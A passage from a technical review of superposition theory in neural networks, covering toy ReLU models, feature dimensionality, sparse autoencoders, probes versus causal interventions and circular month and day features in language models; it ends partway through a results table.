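# Superposition theory and the features found in trained neural networks: how researchers test whether they match

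## What superposition theories assume and what has to be checked

Superposition is a proposed way for a neural network to represent more properties of its input than a layer has dimensions, by assigning the properties overlapping directions. Researchers have worked out the idea in most detail on very small networks whose contents they chose. It is harder to tell whether the idea fits large trained networks, such as language models, because nobody knows in advance which properties those networks represent.

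A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each made up of neurons. For a given input, each neuron produces a number called its activation. A layer with m neurons has width m, and its activations form a vector in m-dimensional space, called the activation vector. A feature is a property of the input that the network may represent, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a dog". Each feature has a value for each input, usually zero when the property is absent. A feature direction is the pattern of activity across neurons that the feature adds to the activation vector. In the simplest case, this direction lies along a single neuron's axis, and that neuron's activation is the feature's value.

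### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Some neurons come close to representing a single feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves of one orientation and others that respond to dog heads. It also describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to activate this neuron show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to analyze because a single connection between two neurons with five meanings each could represent 25 relations.

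Olah and colleagues saw a possible cause in the same network. In one layer, a neuron detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the car signal spreads over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, because a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern notion to earlier work on embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh.

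Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the hypothesis its geometric form. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m. Almost perpendicular directions still overlap a little, so one active feature makes absent features look slightly active. If most features are rarely active, few of these false signals arise on any one input, later steps can filter out the small ones, and a network may gain more by storing extra features than it loses through the remaining errors. When there are more features than neurons, each feature can't have its own neuron, so one would expect to see polysemantic neurons.

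### The additive model and the definition of superposition

The theory starts from an equation for the activation vector h. With n features, whose values on a given input are f₁ to fₙ and whose directions are w₁ to wₙ,

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ.

The features can be complicated functions of the input, and only the step from feature values to activations is linear. One practical reason to expect this form, given by Elhage and colleagues, is that a neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of activations, so it can select a feature in a single step if that feature lies along a direction.

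The simplest way to read feature i is to take the dot product of h with wᵢ, which measures how far h extends in that direction. If every direction has length 1, the result is

wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ, summed over all j other than i.

The sum is the interference. A term in it vanishes if the two directions are perpendicular or if feature j is inactive.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) define superposition by two conditions on a set of features in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. First, the features' directions must overlap, meaning that each has a non-zero dot product with at least one other in the set. Second, some decoder, a function from activation vectors back to feature values, must recover every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance. They measure accuracy by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the decoder's mean squared error to the feature's variance.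 A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always guesses the feature's average value scores 0.

This differs from the criterion in *Toy Models of Superposition*, under which a linear representation is in superposition when the matrix of dot products between feature directions has no inverse. That is true whenever n exceeds m, whether or not a decoder can recover the feature values. Two directions at 80 degrees in a plane satisfy the definition of Prieto and colleagues, because they overlap and a decoder can separate them exactly, but they do not meet the older criterion. In the case of interest, there are more features than dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable and the open question is whether the values can be recovered.

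*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a small example to show that how well a feature can be recovered depends on the decoder. Two features share one neuron, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A decoder that takes a positive h to mean the first feature and a negative h to mean the second fails only when both are active, because h is then 0, as it is when neither is active. Its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.95 if each feature is active on one input in twenty. A linear decoder, which can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant, never exceeds R² = 0.5, however rare the features are. A poor linear score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

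How many features can be active at once also depends on how strict the recovery requirement is. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) considers the easier task of recovering which features are active, without their exact values. Roughly, a layer of width m can do this for every combination of up to √m active features, or for nearly every combination when the number of active features is proportional to m.

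### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A layer with two neurons can store two features, one on each neuron's axis. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees gives w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron's activation is then 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂, and the second's is 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂. Both neurons now respond to both features, so an observer who looked at them one at a time would call them polysemantic.

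The two directions are still perpendicular. Their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so reading along w₁ gives f₁ with no interference, and the two features need only two dimensions. Shi and colleagues use this case to explain why the definition refers to the angles between feature directions, which a rotation preserves even though it changes what each neuron responds to. Polysemantic neurons therefore do not prove the superposition hypothesis, although they motivated it.

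In some parts of a network, the neuron axes are no more significant than any other directions. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying an invertible linear map to word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words) and undoing it in the weights that follow leaves the network computing exactly the same function. The same holds for the residual stream in a transformer, the usual architecture of language models. The residual stream is a running total to which each layer adds its output. Where an activation function acts on each neuron separately, the axes do matter, which somewhat favors features that line up with them.

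### What a trained network leaves unknown

In a toy model, the experimenter chooses the features and sets how often each is active, how large its values are and how it varies with the others. The model is typically a small network that compresses the features through a narrow layer and reconstructs them with a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Training produces the feature directions, which are the columns of a weight matrix, so the experimenter can check for superposition by calculating their dot products and the decoding errors.

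Researchers can inspect a trained language model's weights and compute its activation vectors for any input, but they aren't given a list of its features or their number, values or directions. Prieto and colleagues note that researchers who study superposition in such models must first assume a set of linearly represented features. For these models, the additive equation is also an assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, counts it among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs.

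More data alone would not identify a network's features, because different sets of features can describe the same activations. In the additive model h = Wf, the columns of W are the feature directions. For any invertible matrix A, h also equals (WA)(A⁻¹f), which gives the same activations with different directions and feature values. Choosing between these descriptions requires a further assumption, usually sparsity, which means that few features are active on any one input. But superposition theory also assumes sparsity, so a method that relies on it may impose the structure it appears to find. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) says it is still unclear whether linear representation and superposition describe how networks represent information, and calls for tools that separate what a recovery method imposes from what the network contains.

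Most of the available tests use linear probes, sparse autoencoders or interventions.

A linear probe is a linear map that researchers fit to labelled examples to predict a named property from activation vectors. Researchers must think of the property first, and high accuracy shows only that the information can be read from the activations, which doesn't establish that the network uses it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels to rebuild the activation vectors of the network being studied. It rebuilds each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, which has one direction for each of the autoencoder's units, or latents. *Methodological disaster zone* explains that this method assumes the network being studied stores at least some features along directions that may overlap. Accurate rebuilding alone therefore cannot confirm that assumption.

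In an intervention, researchers remove, replace or add a component of an activation and measure the effect on the output. For example, they can test a feature direction by subtracting fᵢwᵢ from the activation vector and running the later layers on the result.

### Three meanings of "feature"

Researchers use "feature" for at least three things. It can mean a property of the data. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as a human-interpretable input property encoded in the activations, and gives "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" as possible features of the word "dog". It can also mean one of the directions into which a good description splits the activation vectors. A third meaning is a unit that later layers use to compute the output.

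*Toy Models of Superposition* uses a working definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admits that this definition is slightly circular. The paper hesitates to require that features be understandable, because a network that predicts protein folding might rely on chemical structure that no human has yet understood.

Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* gives an example in which a latent fits some meanings of "feature" but not others. A layer represents four kinds of object: blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers read colour and shape independently, so the computation uses blue, red, square and circle as its units. A sparse autoencoder with four latents, trained on the layer's activations, can assign one latent to each kind of object. It then needs only one active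 latent per input, whereas a dictionary of colours and shapes would need two. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations, but training favours the sparser one. The resulting latent for blue squares matches a real property of the data and describes the activations economically, but no later layer reads "blue square" as a unit.

As the Apollo researchers said in the discussion below their post, sparse autoencoders do not always learn combinations. If three colours and three shapes were active at once, a dictionary of pairs would need nine latents and a dictionary of parts only six. The researchers claim only that the sparsest description of one layer need not be the one the network uses, and that the layer's activations alone cannot show whether it is. One commenter replied that these activations are still a good place to start because they contain all the information needed for the model's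 prediction. That seems right, but it does not solve the colour-and-shape problem.

### Six claims about a feature

The evidence is indirect, so it helps to state exactly what each result supports. Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims, which require progressively more detailed evidence.

| Claim about a feature | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Encoded | Some decoder predicts the feature's value better than a guess that ignores the activations. |
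| Readable | A decoder of a stated kind reaches a stated accuracy. |
| Identified | A method recovers the feature direction itself, apart from its order in the list, its sign and its scale. |
| Replaceable without changing behaviour | The network behaves as before when a reconstruction takes the place of the original activation vector. |
| Causally used | An intervention on the feature changes the output through the pathway that the claim names. |
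| Part of a correct explanation | The account predicts the effects of changes to which nobody fitted it. |

Each claim does not always imply the ones before it. A feature can be readable, for instance, while its direction remains unidentified. Classical results on dictionary learning, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) reviews, guarantee a unique dictionary when few features are active at a time and their combinations are varied enough. The features of real networks violate these conditions because they tend to occur together. In the extreme case, two features always have equal values, so the activations contain only the sum of their directions, w₁ + w₂, and the separate directions cannot be recovered from it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves uniqueness under a different condition, that the dictionary is efficient enough compared with the true one. It also derives predictions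 that researchers can check on real models: features found by small sparse autoencoders should persist in larger ones, and autoencoders trained on different data should learn overlapping features.

How well a probe can read information from a network's activations doesn't always match whether the network uses that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports mismatches in both directions in a vision transformer trained to count black shapes on a grid. The network keeps a separate activation vector for each patch of the image. In the final layers, linear probes could read the total count from the patches that contained objects with over 90% accuracy, but copying those vectors from one image's run into another's left the predicted count unchanged. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, yet copying an object's vector from a two-object image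 into a one-object image changed the prediction from one to two. The count may have been present in the middle layers in a form that linear probes read badly, as in the example of two features on one neuron. The final-layer mismatch is harder to explain as a limitation of the probes, because they read the count accurately there.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, report a similar gap in a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They split its activations into sparse-autoencoder latents and ranked these by alignment with a probe for truth and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 12 latents appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing latents that ranked high on both flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed, against 6% for latents that ranked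 high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. When they repeated the test over five random seeds, the difference was smaller, 10.5% against 5.9%. The comparison also somewhat favours the shared latents, which were selected partly for their influence on the same answer. The study covers only one model and one task, but the weak effect of the latents that ranked high only for the probe is a reasonable warning against assuming that a model uses the information a probe can decode.

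A successful intervention also leaves an explanation incomplete. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that if changing a component changes the output, this shows that the change is enough to have that effect. Changing other components might do the same, and the network might not normally depend on this one. Stronger claims need more varied evidence, such as Olah and colleagues gathered for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. They tested the neurons on natural and artificial images, worked out a curve-detecting procedure from the weights, and then reproduced much of the neurons' behaviour by setting weights by hand to carry out that procedure. They could already see the neuron that represented each feature, an advantage that superposition removes.

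In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be interpreted as stronger than their methods allowed. Much of this depends on verbs such as "encodes", which they treated as potentially causal, although some authors may have meant only that a probe could read the property.

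## How assumed feature values lead to predicted arrangements

Most theoretical work on superposition starts from the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. They assumed that features outnumber neurons and that each feature is rarely active. For example, few passages of text mention Martin Luther King. They also assumed that some features matter more to the task than others, as a floppy-ear detector does for an image classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart.

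### The ReLU toy model

In the artificial data, each feature fᵢ is zero with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The features are independent, and in most of the experiments they share the same p. The network compresses the n feature values into m numbers, h = Wf, and then reconstructs them:

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWf + b).

The entries of WᵀW are the dot products between feature directions. Before the ReLU, output i is therefore ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ plus the interference from other features plus a bias bᵢ, which is a constant that training also adjusts. Because the same matrix compresses and reconstructs, there is no doubt about which direction belongs to which feature. Training minimizes the average over inputs of

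L = Σ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f′ᵢ)²,

where the weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions, making each feature 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was always active, the network stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other fifteen. When features were active less often, it stored more of them. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in pairs that point in opposite directions (wⱼ = −wᵢ), and the most important kept their own dimensions longest. A network without the ReLU stored only the top five features, however rarely features were active.

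The loss explains the difference. For the network without a ReLU, Elhage and colleagues show that it behaves like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wⱼ · wᵢ)², with the second sum over all pairs of different features.

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. Without the ReLU, representing an extra feature never lowers the first sum by more than its overlaps raise the second. With the ReLU, when only feature i is active, with value 1, every other output j should be zero and equals ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ). A negative dot product adds no error, because the ReLU turns it into zero. A slightly negative bias also removes the error from small positive overlaps. It lowers the outputs of active features too, but training compensates by making the directions longer. As p falls, inputs with several active features become rare compared with inputs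 that have just one, so the case where negative overlaps add no error accounts for more of the loss.

### Two features in one dimension

To find out what changes a feature's outcome, Elhage and colleagues reduced the model to two features and one dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and p from 1 to 0.01, training ten networks at each point. They also calculated the loss for three candidate matrices: W = [1, 0] stores only the first feature, W = [0, 1] only the second, and W = [1, −1] both. A map of which candidate has the lowest loss at each combination of importance and sparsity is called a phase diagram, after the charts that show when water is ice, liquid or steam. Its boundaries are sharp because they lie where one candidate's loss drops below another's.

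Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features share one neuron and an active feature always has the value 1. Suppose each feature is independently active with probability p = 0.05. If the network stores only the first feature and outputs 0 for the second, it makes an error of 1 whenever the second is active, so its average error is 0.05. If it uses W = [1, −1], it fails only when both features are active, which happens with probability p² = 0.0025. Both outputs are then wrong by 1, so the average total error is 2p² = 0.005, a tenth of the error from dropping one feature.

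This saving depends on the decoder. The best linear decoder has an R² of 0.5, compared with about 0.95 for the ReLU, so it leaves half of each feature's variance as error, a total of 0.0475 for the two features. Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing the average of the other gives the same error, so a network with a linear decoder would gain nothing from storing both.

Depending on its importance, a feature can be dropped, share a dimension with another feature, or have the dimension to itself. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance I. The loss is Ip if the network drops the second feature, p if it drops the first, and (1 + I)p² if it stores both. To minimize the loss at p = 0.05, the network should drop the second feature if I is below 1/19, store both if I is between 1/19 and 19, and give the second feature the whole dimension if I is above 19. The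 middle range shrinks as p rises and disappears at p = 1/2. For larger p, the network should store only the more important feature.

The exact boundary depends on the model's bias and on how feature values are distributed. The model of Elhage and colleagues has a bias, which can output a dropped feature's average value instead of 0. For two equally important on/off features, each active with probability p, this reduces the loss of dropping one from p to p(1 − p). Storing both then gives a lower loss only when p is below 1/3, rather than 1/2. If active features instead take values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the original data, each output is wrong only by the smaller of the two values when both are active. The loss is then p²/3 for storing both and p/3 − p²/4 for dropping one, so storing both is better whenever p is below 4/7. For two features that are each active half the time, the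 network should therefore drop one if they are on/off features and store both if their values vary. These figures leave the biases of the stored pair at zero, so they compare particular solutions rather than the best possible ones.

The three candidate matrices also leave out at least one solution that training can reach. Shi and colleagues cite a comment on the original paper in which Tom McGrath calculated this solution for the two-feature model without a bias. When both features are important and often active, the two weights can have the same sign and each settle near 0.71 in magnitude. The network then stores the sum of the features and cannot recover them separately, even though they are independent in the data.

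### Feature dimensionality

With more features and dimensions, features can share space in more ways than opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues measure a feature's share with its dimensionality,

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², with the sum over all features j, including i itself.

A feature at right angles to all the others has Dᵢ = 1. In an opposite pair of unit vectors, each feature has a squared dot product of 1 with itself and 1 with its partner, so Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to each other have dot products of −1/2 with one another, so Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In a regular pentagon, each vector has a dot product of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two. The squares of these four dot products add up to 1.5, so Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5.

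In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) call the same quantity capacity and prove that its sum over all features cannot exceed m. The triangle and the pentagon both reach this limit in two dimensions, since three features with capacity 2/3 each and five with capacity 2/5 each both total 2.

Elhage and colleagues calculated dimensionalities for networks that stored up to 400 identical features in 30 dimensions. As they varied p, the values clustered at 1/2, 2/3 and 2/5, along with 3/4 for tetrahedra and 3/8 for square antiprisms, instead of changing smoothly. The features had split into small groups in perpendicular subspaces, so each feature could interfere only with others in its group. For example, five features in three dimensions formed a triangle, with each feature at 2/3, and an opposite pair, with each at 1/2, rather than all five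 having a value of 3/5.

Making the features unequal distorts these shapes, and a large enough difference produces a different arrangement. Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged in a pentagon, each active on 5% of inputs, and changed how often one of them was active. When it was active more often, the others moved away from it, and when it was active less often, they moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement became two opposite pairs, with the rare feature not represented. They called some of this structure "too elegant to be true" and thought at least part of it was probably specific to the toy model.

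### How the distribution of values decides the prediction

The two-feature example suggests that p alone does not determine whether sharing pays. Scherlis and colleagues derived an exact condition for a different toy model, whose task is to compute a single number, y = Σ vᵢfᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each of its m neurons squares a weighted sum of the features, and the network adds up the squares and a bias. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best bias, the expected loss is

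(k − 1) Σ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², with the second sum over all pairs of different features.

Here k is the feature's fourth moment divided by the square of its second moment, E[f⁴]/E[f²]². It is large when most of a feature's variation comes from rare, extreme values. The first sum is the loss from giving features the wrong weight. The second is the loss from products such as f₁f₂, which overlapping directions add to the output although the target contains only squares. A larger k increases the loss from neglecting a feature relative to the loss from interference.

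Scherlis and colleagues then ask how much the loss falls as a feature receives more capacity. If k is greater than 3, the first part of a dimension given to a feature reduces the loss more than the last part, so the best solution spreads dimensions over several features of similar importance. If k is less than 3, the reverse is true, and the best solution gives whole dimensions to the m most important features and drops the rest. If k is exactly 3, as it is for a normal distribution, sharing dimensions brings no gain.

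Even above the threshold, features share dimensions only if their importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where the number of available dimensions determines λ. Features above this range each get their own dimension, and features below it get none. For k = 3.6, the range runs from 0.77λ to λ, so features must be of similar importance to share dimensions. For k = 36, the range starts at 0.06λ.

The ratio k = E[f⁴]/E[f²]² depends on both how often a feature is active and what values it takes when active. It equals the same ratio for the active values alone, divided by the probability p that the feature is active, so sparser features have a higher k. Suppose two kinds of feature are each active half the time. If an active feature is equally likely to be +1 or −1, then E[f⁴] and E[f²] are both 1/2, which gives k = 2. If its active values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, then E[f⁴] = 1/10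 and E[f²] = 1/6, which gives k = 3.6. The theory predicts sharing only when k is above 3, so it predicts none for the first kind and some for the second, although both are equally sparse. Sharing becomes worthwhile below p = 1/3 for the first kind and below p = 0.6 for the second. If active values follow a normal distribution centred on zero, it becomes worthwhile at any p below 1.

The two-feature ReLU calculation gave similar limits, 1/3 for on/off features and 4/7 for evenly spread ones. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, because the two models have different tasks and the ReLU model's features are never negative. The threshold of 3 holds for the quadratic model with mean-zero features and would need to be derived again for any other network.

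Scherlis and colleagues compared phase diagrams for both models, training each with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU activation functions (GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU). The diagram for their own model had the same outline each time, with a sudden jump from dropped to fully represented when features were often active and a region of sharing when they were rare. Within that region, the two models arranged features differently. In the ReLU autoencoder, many features stayed close to a dimensionality of 1/2, as in opposite pairs. In their own model, dimensionality rose steadily from 0 to 1 with importance, and all the shared features formed one large group in which each overlapped with many others. This difference affects how readable a network is, because a suitable rotation of the neurons can leave each one responding to only a few features when the features form small groups, but not when they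 form one large group.

To apply a condition of this kind to a language model, researchers would need to know each feature's values on many inputs, not just how often it is active. They would also need to know what loss the layer is effectively minimizing.

### Large numbers of identical features

The polygons come from fairly small models, and a layer of a language model can have thousands of dimensions. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, solved the ReLU model for very large numbers of identical, independent features, using separate matrices to compress and reconstruct. In networks with up to 8,192 features, each output receives small amounts of interference from many others. No small set of them dominates, so their sum behaves like normally distributed noise. Output i is then

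f′ᵢ = ReLU(a(fᵢ + νᵢ) + b),

where νᵢ is the noise. Just three numbers determine the loss: the scale a, the bias b and the standard deviation σ of the noise. Trained networks were close to this uniform solution. In one with 512 features and p = 0.045, a averaged 1.29 and b averaged −0.18, and each varied between features with a standard deviation of only 0.01.

Training can set a and b freely, but the width of the layer limits how small the noise can be:

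σ² ≥ (4p − 3p²)/12 × (n/m − 1).

For features active on 1% of inputs, σ is at least 0.06 with two features per dimension and at least 0.17 with ten. Active values average 0.5, so the noise with ten features per dimension is large enough to distort many of them.

Cowsik and colleagues also built weights by hand from a regular pattern of +1s and −1s, and these weights reach this minimum. A picture of the matrix looks like a Persian rug, while trained weights look random, yet both gave essentially the same loss. The exact directions therefore make no difference to the loss in this regime, as long as their total overlap is as small as the width allows.

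The solution also shows how the error depends on sparsity. When m/n is much smaller than p, the error per feature is proportional to p, about what the network would get by dropping every feature. When m/n is much larger than p but still small, the error falls to roughly p²n/m, up to logarithmic factors. The two-feature example has the same change from p to p². Replacing the ReLU with another function that acts on each output separately can reduce the error only by a constant factor. Most of the remaining error is in the values of active features, because the bias removes most false signals from inactive ones.

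If a large network had many similar features, researchers should therefore look for overlaps of a predictable overall size between the feature directions, not triangles or pentagons. But real features surely differ in importance and frequency, and the Persian Rug solution does not cover that case.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) prove limits on how much error superposition can remove in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*. They keep the features equally important but let their values be positive or negative with equal probability. They also omit the bias and replace the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube. They measure how far the error falls below that of a network that always outputs zero. If no directions overlap, this reduction is at most of order pm, where p is the probability that a feature is active and m is the number of dimensions. With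 overlap and a power q, the reduction can reach order pmᵠ when features are rare enough and there are more than mᵠ of them. For the cube and ten dimensions, that is up to 100 times the reduction without overlap, ignoring constants. When q = 1, the network is linear and overlap brings no improvement, as in the model of Elhage and colleagues.

Their upper and lower limits agree only when p is below roughly m⁻ᵠ, which is one input in a thousand in this example. For more frequent features the limits diverge, and simulations with 6,000 features did not show which is closer to the truth. For many common value distributions, including the normal distribution, the reduction is also at most on the order of m, however the directions overlap. The benefit of superposition thus depends on the activation function as much as on sparsity, so a figure from one toy model may not hold for a network with different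 neurons.

### When training stops short of the prediction

These calculations describe the best arrangement, which training does not always find. Elhage and colleagues noticed that training had trouble moving from one arrangement to another, so for some experiments they trained the same model several times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found a related problem when repeating the phase diagram with 20 dimensions and between 20 and 160 equally important features. With 20 features, each can have its own dimension, so none should share. After 1,500 training steps, however, Bal's measure classified about 8% of the features as sharing when p was 0.05, and 82% when p was 0.01. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the error was close to zero. A feature that is active on one input in a hundred appears in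 few training batches, so its direction takes longer to settle. The directions of the rarest features in a language model could overlap for the same reason, even if the layer had room to separate them.

Bal also describes a new regime of "diffuse sharing" for 160 features with p = 0.01. Their dimensionality was about 0.08, below Bal's threshold of 0.1 for sharing, but their directions had an average squared length of 1.40, so the network had not dropped them. The new regime probably comes from an error in the dimensionality formula, which is printed with ‖wᵢ‖² instead of the standard ‖wᵢ‖⁴. Correcting this by multiplying 0.08 by 1.40 gives about 0.11, close to the maximum possible average of 0.125 for 160 features in 20 dimensions. The features therefore seem to share the space almost as fully as possible, much as in the Persian Rug solution.

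The same mistake would also explain why Bal reports that all 160 features have their own dimension when they are always active, which is impossible in a layer of width 20. The finding about under-training is better supported, because it also relies on the reconstruction error.

### Predictions for trained networks

Researchers could check several of these predictions in a trained network once they have estimated its features. Each prediction depends on an assumption that may not hold in that network, so a failed prediction could mean the assumption was wrong rather than that the network doesn't use superposition. The table leaves out correlated features, which change some of the predicted arrangements, and predictions about loss scaling and adversarial vulnerability.

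| Prediction | Assumption it depends on |
|---|---|
| The most important features overlap little with others, and less important ones share dimensions. | Limited width is the reason for sharing, and researchers can measure a feature's importance without using its direction. |
| Among equally important features, rarer ones have lower dimensionality. | Features are active independently, their active values have similar distributions, and training has lasted long enough for the rare ones. |
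| Features with a fourth-moment ratio below 3 do not share dimensions. | Features are independent with mean 0, and the layer's task resembles the quadratic model. |
| Dimensionalities cluster at fractions such as 1/2, 2/3 and 2/5. | Features are independent, equally important and equally frequent, and the layer behaves like the small ReLU autoencoder. |
| Within a small group of features that share dimensions, the strongest overlaps are negative. | Feature values are never negative, and later steps remove negative signals as a ReLU does. |
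| Interference is close to normally distributed, and total overlap is near the minimum for the layer's width. | The layer stores a very large number of independent features with the same importance and value distribution. |
| A nonlinear decoder recovers shared features much more accurately than any linear one. | Features that share dimensions are rarely active together, and the decoder's nonlinearity suits their values. |

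## Correlated features and circular representations

The toy models described so far draw every feature independently, but features of real text tend to occur together. A page that mentions January is more likely to mention February than August. When features are independent, interference carries no information about the feature being reconstructed, so the network can only keep it small or remove it with the ReLU. When features i and j tend to be active together, a positive overlap between their directions means that j raises output i when that output should be high. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference, and it favours arrangements other than the opposite pairs and polygons seen with independent features.

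### How one feature helps to reconstruct another

Suppose two features always have the same value f, and a network stores both in one dimension with w₁ = w₂ = 0.71. Without a bias or ReLU, each output is 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂ = f, so the reconstruction is exact even though half of each output is interference from the other feature.

Prieto and colleagues extend this to many features with a standard result about linear autoencoders. A linear network of width m reconstructs the feature values best when WᵀW projects them onto their top m principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. If the values vary only along these directions, the error is zero and the interference in output i is (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, a fixed fraction of the signal when values are measured from their averages. A linear network gains nothing from storing extra independent features, but it can carry many more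 than m features if they vary together in only m ways.

The feature directions are also shorter in this solution. In a projection onto m dimensions, their squared lengths add up to m. If twelve features varied only within a plane and were treated equally, each would have a squared length of 1/6, and five sixths of every output would come from the other features. A network that relies on the ReLU to filter interference needs squared lengths near 1, so their total is about 12 instead of 2. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, therefore favours the shared solution. A narrow layer favours it too, because its few dimensions leave little room for other solutions.

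A small experiment by Prieto and colleagues shows how the arrangement changes with the number of dimensions. They generated twelve artificial "months" by picking a random point on a circle and making each month more likely to be active the closer it lay to that point. ReLU autoencoders with fewer than six dimensions arranged the twelve directions around a circle. With six to ten dimensions, they formed opposite pairs, as they do when features are independent. The switch came at six dimensions, the minimum needed for six opposite pairs. With twelve dimensions, the directions became perpendicular.

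### Word data with known features

Prieto and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on word occurrences in Wikipedia text, where the features are known and their correlations are realistic. Each sample listed which of 10,000 frequent words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters, such as sports, verbs and proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored them.

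For example, the network reconstructs the word "Beatles" very poorly when given that word alone. In real passages, the R² for "Beatles" is above 0.5 because related words, including the band members' surnames, raise its output. The context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained the word. When the related words appear without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU keep its output low, so the network combines constructive interference with filtering.

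In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months form a circle in calendar order when their directions are projected onto their top two principal components. The same analysis of the raw word data gives the same circle. "Christmas" lies on December's side of the circle, so a mention of December helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". If a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel because they point in all directions around the circle.

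A linear decoder recovered the months from this network with an R² of 0.98. Because a linear decoder cannot extract from a plane twelve values that vary separately, the month directions must extend well beyond the plane in which they form a circle. The circle captures the largest part of their shared variation, but not all of it.

For rarer words, the network may store little beyond what they share with related words. Words with an R² below 0.3 still formed meaningful clusters, so a word's place in a cluster doesn't show that its value can be recovered. Clusters of similar directions also aren't evidence against superposition, even though the independent-feature model predicts that features will avoid such overlaps.

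Prieto and colleagues again found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer that they trained to list the words seen so far in a passage. Neither this task nor the autoencoder's involves calendar arithmetic.

### Day and month circles in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found similar circles in pretrained language models and proposed that some features have more than one dimension. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might fail the first condition, since they could vary independently. A set of dog breeds, only one of which applies at a time, would fail the second. Real data seldom meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers used two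 scores to measure how nearly a set of points can be split in each way.

To search for irreducible features, the researchers started from the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned. They reasoned that an autoencoder would cover a two-dimensional feature with many latents pointing in similar directions, because it could then reconstruct each point with fewer active latents. They clustered latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and looked at the principal components of the result. This revealed circles for the days of the week and the months in both GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small. Among 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, the day, month and year clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores, which is high but not enough for the scores alone to have singled them out.

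To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right day or month a higher score than the others.

| Model | Correct day answers, out of 49 | Correct month answers, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
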